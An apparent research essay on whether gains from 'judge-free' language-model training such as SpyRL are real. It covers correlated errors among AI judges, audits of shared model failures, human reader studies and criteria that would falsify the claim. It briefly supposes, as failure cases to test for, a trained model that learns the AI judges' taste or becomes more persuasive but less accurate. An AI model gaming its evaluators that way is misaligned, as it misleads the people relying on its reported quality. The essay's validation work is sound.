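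Most researchers check only for agreement or don't check at all. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers used language models to measure something. The researchers checked convergent validity in 38 tasks and reported no validation in eight. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind of validity evidence.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes arranging nine existing language-model metrics in the same kind of table, to separate a model's traits from the effects of how researchers measure them. For instance, if translating a question changes a model's answers but paraphrasing it does not, the model has a problem with translation rather than a general instability.

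### Validity as an argument

Even a perfect table of correlations doesn't establish what the measures have in common. Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. For example, a GPT-4o win rate of 80% is good evidence that GPT-4o prefers these stories, but much weaker evidence that they are better.

Messick describes how a measure can be too narrow, leaving out part of the quality it is meant to measure, or too broad, responding to something irrelevant. ROUGE-L has both faults as a measure of summary quality, because it doesn't check whether a sentence is true and it gives credit for using the reference's wording.

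In Messick's view, no single kind of evidence is required. He asks for "a compelling argument" that the available evidence justifies the interpretation, even when some relevant evidence is missing. The lack of an outcome trial for fiction therefore doesn't rule out validation, but the other evidence has to be better to make up for it.

The argument also has to rule out trivial explanations. Zhicheng Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027) describes a study in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that researchers had attributed to GPT models. A team that relies on an AI judge should at least check that its win rates hold up when it rewords the judge's instructions.

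### How agreement can mislead

Suppose two judges' scores contain nothing about quality. Each is the sum of a shared error S, such as a liking for ornate prose, and some noise of its own:

E1 = S + u1

E2 = S + u2

If S has a variance of 0.6 and each noise term has a variance of 0.4, S explains 60% of the variance in each score, and the scores correlate at 0.6 / √(1 × 1), or 0.6. They would also correlate at 0.6 if Q explained 60% of the variance in each, so the correlation can't distinguish the two cases. Discriminant evidence sometimes can, because a liking for ornate prose would probably also raise both judges' ratings of accuracy, which style shouldn't affect.

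Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If the errors of n judges correlate at r, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. This is the number of judges divided by the design effect, the correction for several judgments by one reader. Five judges with r = 0.7 count as 5 / 3.8, or about 1.3. However many judges the team adds, the total can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.4 here.

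Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families as judges. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the judges' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

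In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges built from small open models counted as only 3.5 independent judges, and three leading judges from different companies counted as 1.4. Treating every vote as independent showed a significant difference between responses in up to 28% of the comparisons where a proper test found none. Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the overlap but didn't produce the most accurate verdicts. Six leading judges and five small ones counted as 3.8, and their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone.

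In this formula, r is the correlation between the judges' errors. Calculating it requires trusted answers, because two judges who agree about a story may both be right.

### An audit for shared mistakes

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (April 2026), Kuai, Jiang and colleagues offer a more detailed check for pairs of models. They tested 18 models from six families on multiple-choice questions. Any two models will often fail the same hard question, so the researchers looked for shared failures on easy ones.

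For each pair, the audit estimates a question's difficulty d from the share of the other models that get it wrong. It then estimates each model's chance of failing at that difficulty, p1 and p2. If the models fail independently, both will fail with probability p1 × p2. The question contributes

(1 − d) × (1 − p1 × p2)

to the pair's index if both models fail, and −(1 − d) × p1 × p2 otherwise. The index is the average over all questions. Suppose d, p1 and p2 are all 0.1. A shared failure then adds 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89. If they are all 0.8, it adds only 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.07. To see how large an index could arise by chance, the researchers simulate models that fail independently with the same probabilities.

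A companion measure covers questions that both models get wrong. It checks whether they choose the same wrong answer more often than that answer's popularity among the other models would predict, and gives more weight to unlikely matches.

Kuai and colleagues found significant dependence within and across model families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then had three models judge the others' answers to different questions. The more a judge's failures overlapped with another model's, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be. The rank correlations were 0.51 for the index and 0.52 for the companion measure. Plain correlation between the models' results was almost unrelated to the judge's reliability (0.06), so a single value of r may miss the kind of overlap that matters most.

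The evidence has weaknesses. On a separate mathematics test, Kuai and colleagues tried six weightings of easy questions and found a significant link with only one, although the companion measure still correlated at 0.46. Approval is also less reliable for any model that is often wrong, even if the judge is unbiased, which could explain part of the link. The audit also did little to improve a panel of judges. Majority voting was 84.7% accurate, weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and allowing for dependence as well raised it to 88.2%.

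The audit still suggests a useful check for judge-free training. A team could plant contradictions in stories and measure whether SpyRL's detectors and GPT-4o miss the same obvious ones. If they do, GPT-4o is a poor check on the detectors' votes. The companion measure would need adapting because it relies on multiple-choice answers.

### SpyRL's results from automatic measures

Wang and colleagues trained separate SpyRL models for summaries, stories and mathematics. They used two sizes of Qwen3, and the table gives the main results for the smaller one. Win rates are against the untrained model unless stated otherwise.

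| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o compares summaries | 73.9% wins, averaged over five datasets |
| GPT-4o compares stories and other writing | 81.3% on WritingPrompts, 75.1% on WritingBench |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash repeats both comparisons | 79.8% for summaries, 81.8% and 81.4% for writing |
| ROUGE-L for summaries | 26.6 before training, 31.1 after |
| Detectors' votes against GPT-4o's rankings, 100 games per task | More votes went with worse ranks |
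| Accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks | 41.4% before training, 50.4% after |
| Comparison with rubric training by GPT-4o | 48.9% and 48.2% on the two writing sets |
| Ten doctoral students compare writing | 80.0% and 85.0% on the two writing sets |

The GPT-4o win rates are too large to be noise. Wang and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and also compared each untrained model with itself, which gave win rates between 50.0% and 53.1%. Nearly all of these were slightly above 50%, so the procedure may favour one side by a point or two, far less than the gains. Gemini's verdicts make it unlikely that a quirk of GPT-4o explains the results, but they don't rule out a preference that both judges share. If the two judges' errors correlate at 0.56, like those of the three leading judges above, the pair counts as only 1.3 independent judges.

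ROUGE-L adds more, because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Wang and colleagues also tested two rival methods, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, in which a model learns by solving problems it sets itself. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o ranked the three methods in the same order on all five datasets for both model sizes. The gains also extended to meetings and chat messages, although SpyRL's training used government reports. This is good convergent evidence that something about the summaries changed, probably their coverage. Length is the obvious alternative explanation, since a longer summary can match more of the reference and also do better in GPT-4o's evaluation. Wang and colleagues describe no adjustment for length.

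The 100 games add little evidence, because they compare one language model's votes with another's rankings and pool spies with civilians. A spy works from a damaged input, so it should draw more votes and write worse than a civilian. That alone would produce the reported pattern, even if votes among civilians were random. A better check would leave out the spies and compare the civilians' votes with human rankings.

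The mathematics scores come from answer keys, so these preferences don't affect them. Some of the tests are small, and the rise from 6.7% to 20.0% on AIME 2025 means the model solved six problems instead of two. But accuracy also improved on three larger, harder benchmarks, from an average of 35.9% to 42.6%. The Math500 run without a spy lost most of the gain. That run is close to a placebo, though the model still trained on votes.

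However, these scores provide little evidence about writing. The mathematics-trained model won only 40.9% of GPT-4o's comparisons on creative writing and between 41.7% and 45.6% on summaries. Judged by GPT-4o, training improved the model's mathematics but worsened its prose. This provides some discriminant evidence, because it shows that GPT-4o doesn't pick a model's output just because the model was trained with SpyRL.

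The other transfer results suggest what the game teaches. When the summary-trained model wrote stories, it gained most in coherence (64.2% win rate) and consistency (63.1%) and least in novelty (55.8%) and emotion (53.2%), as one would expect from a game about missing content. The story-trained model showed the opposite pattern on WritingPrompts, with win rates of 84.3% for novelty, 76.8% for emotion, 72.3% for coherence and 70.1% for consistency.

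Its largest gains were in qualities specified in the game's writing instructions, such as subtext and fresh imagery, so the instructions may explain much of the improvement. An easy test would be to give the untrained model the same instructions and compare its stories with the trained model's.

In the rubric comparison, the rival model trained on GPT-4o's scores against a written list of criteria. If GPT-4o also judged the final comparison, as it did the others, the test favoured the rival, which makes SpyRL's near parity impressive. But the near parity could also mean that SpyRL gave its model much the same preferences as GPT-4o's without using GPT-4o in training. The rubric model also trained for only 50 iterations, while SpyRL trained for 100, divided between performers and detectors. SpyRL saved about $900 in judging costs, which is an advantage if its stories are equally good.

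### What ten readers add

The blinded study is the best evidence that the stories improved. Ten doctoral students each ranked four anonymous responses to each of 40 prompts. Each set had one response from each of the three training methods and one from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. Half of the 400 prompts came from WritingPrompts and half from WritingBench. SpyRL's responses ranked above the untrained model's 80.0% of the time on WritingPrompts and above Absolute Zero's 74.0%.

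Wang and colleagues give no results for individual readers, so the uncertainty is unknown. Only one reader seems to have seen each prompt, so nobody can measure how well the readers agreed. Suppose each reader judged 20 prompts from WritingPrompts and one reader's choices correlate at 0.3, which is fairly high. With only ten readers, the 95% interval around 80% would then run from about 63% to 97%, which is wide but excludes 50%.

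Like GPT-4o, the readers saw the largest gains on WritingPrompts in emotion and novelty and the smallest in coherence and consistency. This agreement suggests that both responded to the same differences in the stories, but it doesn't show that those differences went beyond vivid prose.

In Appendix D.5, Wang and colleagues treat the readers' choices as correct and measure how well GPT-4o reproduces them. For overall quality, readers also chose SpyRL in 91.0% of the comparisons where GPT-4o chose it. GPT-4o chose SpyRL in 93.8% of the comparisons where readers did. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable stand-in for people.

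Both figures concern only SpyRL's wins. A judge that picked SpyRL every time would catch 100% of them, and about 80% of its picks would match the readers'. Neither figure shows how often GPT-4o picked the other response when readers preferred it, but that can be estimated. Suppose readers chose SpyRL in 80 of 100 comparisons. GPT-4o agreed on 75 of those. If the 75 were 91.0% of its picks for SpyRL, it picked SpyRL about 82 times in all. The other seven or so picks came from the 20 comparisons SpyRL lost, so GPT-4o wrongly picked SpyRL in about 37% of them.

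In the notation used earlier for correcting win rates, s is 0.94 and c is 0.63. Even if readers had no preference, a judge with these error rates would report a win rate of about 65% for SpyRL. This hardly matters for the stories, because people judged them directly, but nobody has done the same for the summaries. If GPT-4o makes the same errors on summaries, its average win rate of 73.9% corresponds to about 65% with human readers, and its lowest, 68.4% on meeting transcripts, corresponds to about 55%. Its errors on summaries could be larger or smaller.

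Readers like these ten would quite likely prefer the trained model's stories. It is much less clear that the spy game caused the improvement, because the study had no placebo run for writing. It also had no behavioural tests, so nobody knows whether the summaries contain more invented claims or the stories have become more alike. Wang and colleagues have released their models and code, so other researchers could run the behavioural tests and human comparisons without training anything. A placebo run would need one machine with eight graphics processors.

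### The minimum evidence for each claim

The three meanings of "judge-free" need different evidence.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No judge computes the reward | The code and prompts behind every part of the reward, and logs from which others can recompute it | Part of the reward is a person's or model's opinion of quality |
| No judge is used anywhere in the pipeline | A dated record of every choice, from the starting model's training to the final evaluation | A judge's score or a preference label affected any of those choices |
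| The gain does not depend on one judge's opinion | A blind human study and either a behavioural test or an outcome trial, with a placebo model and repeated training runs | Any of the results listed below |

SpyRL satisfies the first claim only if "judge" means an outside judge and excludes the detectors. It doesn't satisfy the second, because GPT-4o graded the results.

For the third claim, the team should recruit the intended readers for the human study and report uncertainty with the reader as the unit. For summaries, the team should add planted facts, a count of unsupported claims and, preferably, a trial of what readers learn. For stories, it should add a second group of readers with different tastes, plus tests of variety and contradictions. AI judges are optional, and their scores need correcting with fresh human labels.

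Before seeing the results, the team should write down which ones would make it withdraw or narrow the claim:

- AI judges prefer the trained model, but human readers are evenly split. The model has probably learned the judges' taste. With 780 independent judgments, a 50% result would have an interval of about 46.5% to 53.5%, which is narrow enough to rule out a true win rate of 55%.
- Readers prefer the new summaries, but these keep fewer planted facts or contain more unsupported claims. The model has become more persuasive and less useful.
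- The placebo model does as well against the original as the trained model does. The writing may have improved, but the reward's information didn't cause it.
- The preference disappears when both texts have the same length or readers have more time.
- Scores that the method shouldn't affect rise as much as those it should. Training has then changed something more general than the explanation allows.
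- Only one of several training runs shows the gain.

### Whose standard of quality?

A sceptic might object that these tests still need a judge, just at a different step. People still choose the facts that a summary must keep, recruit the readers, and decide which outcome matters. If every standard has to be checked against another, the checking either never ends or stops at somebody's opinion of good writing.

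The objection is right that a standard must enter somewhere. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about psychological tests, where the line between a trait and an error depends on what the tester wants to measure. A habit of agreeing with every statement spoils an opinion survey, but a psychologist who studies agreeableness may want to measure it. Likewise, an editor who wants spare prose would count a liking for ornate endings as an error, while a reader who enjoys them would consider it good taste.

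But a test can rely on a standard without being circular. Circularity comes from shared errors, and errors exist only relative to some version of Q. Let Q_X be quality as a group of people, X, would judge it with enough time and access to any source. Once a team has named X, Q_X either rose or didn't, and a fair test could show that it didn't.

Besides naming X as its standard, a team has to keep X's judgments out of training so that the test can fail. If a company announced that quality means GPT-4o's score, trained on that score and reported that it went up, nobody would be deceived, but the test could hardly have failed. The team also has to name X before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could try five groups of readers and choose the one that liked the stories.

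A team that does both has a good but incomplete answer to the charge of circularity. Pretraining text includes much of what people like X have written and praised, and preference training may add more, so some of X's standard is always present in training. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, and the same applies here.

This answer also doesn't show that X's standard is good. Messick notes that people can reasonably disagree about what a test should count. Skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of a broader ability that includes communication. A magazine editor and a prize jury could similarly disagree about whether a story should be easy to read. If the claim is that ten doctoral students preferred the stories, the editor and the jury can each decide how much that preference is worth.

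A claim that the stories are simply better is harder to test. Zhicheng Lin describes a theory that a measure is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. Stories may have no single quality that meets this condition. Readers' considered preferences exist, and a better or worse story can change them, so a team can measure these preferences without first settling what makes a story good.
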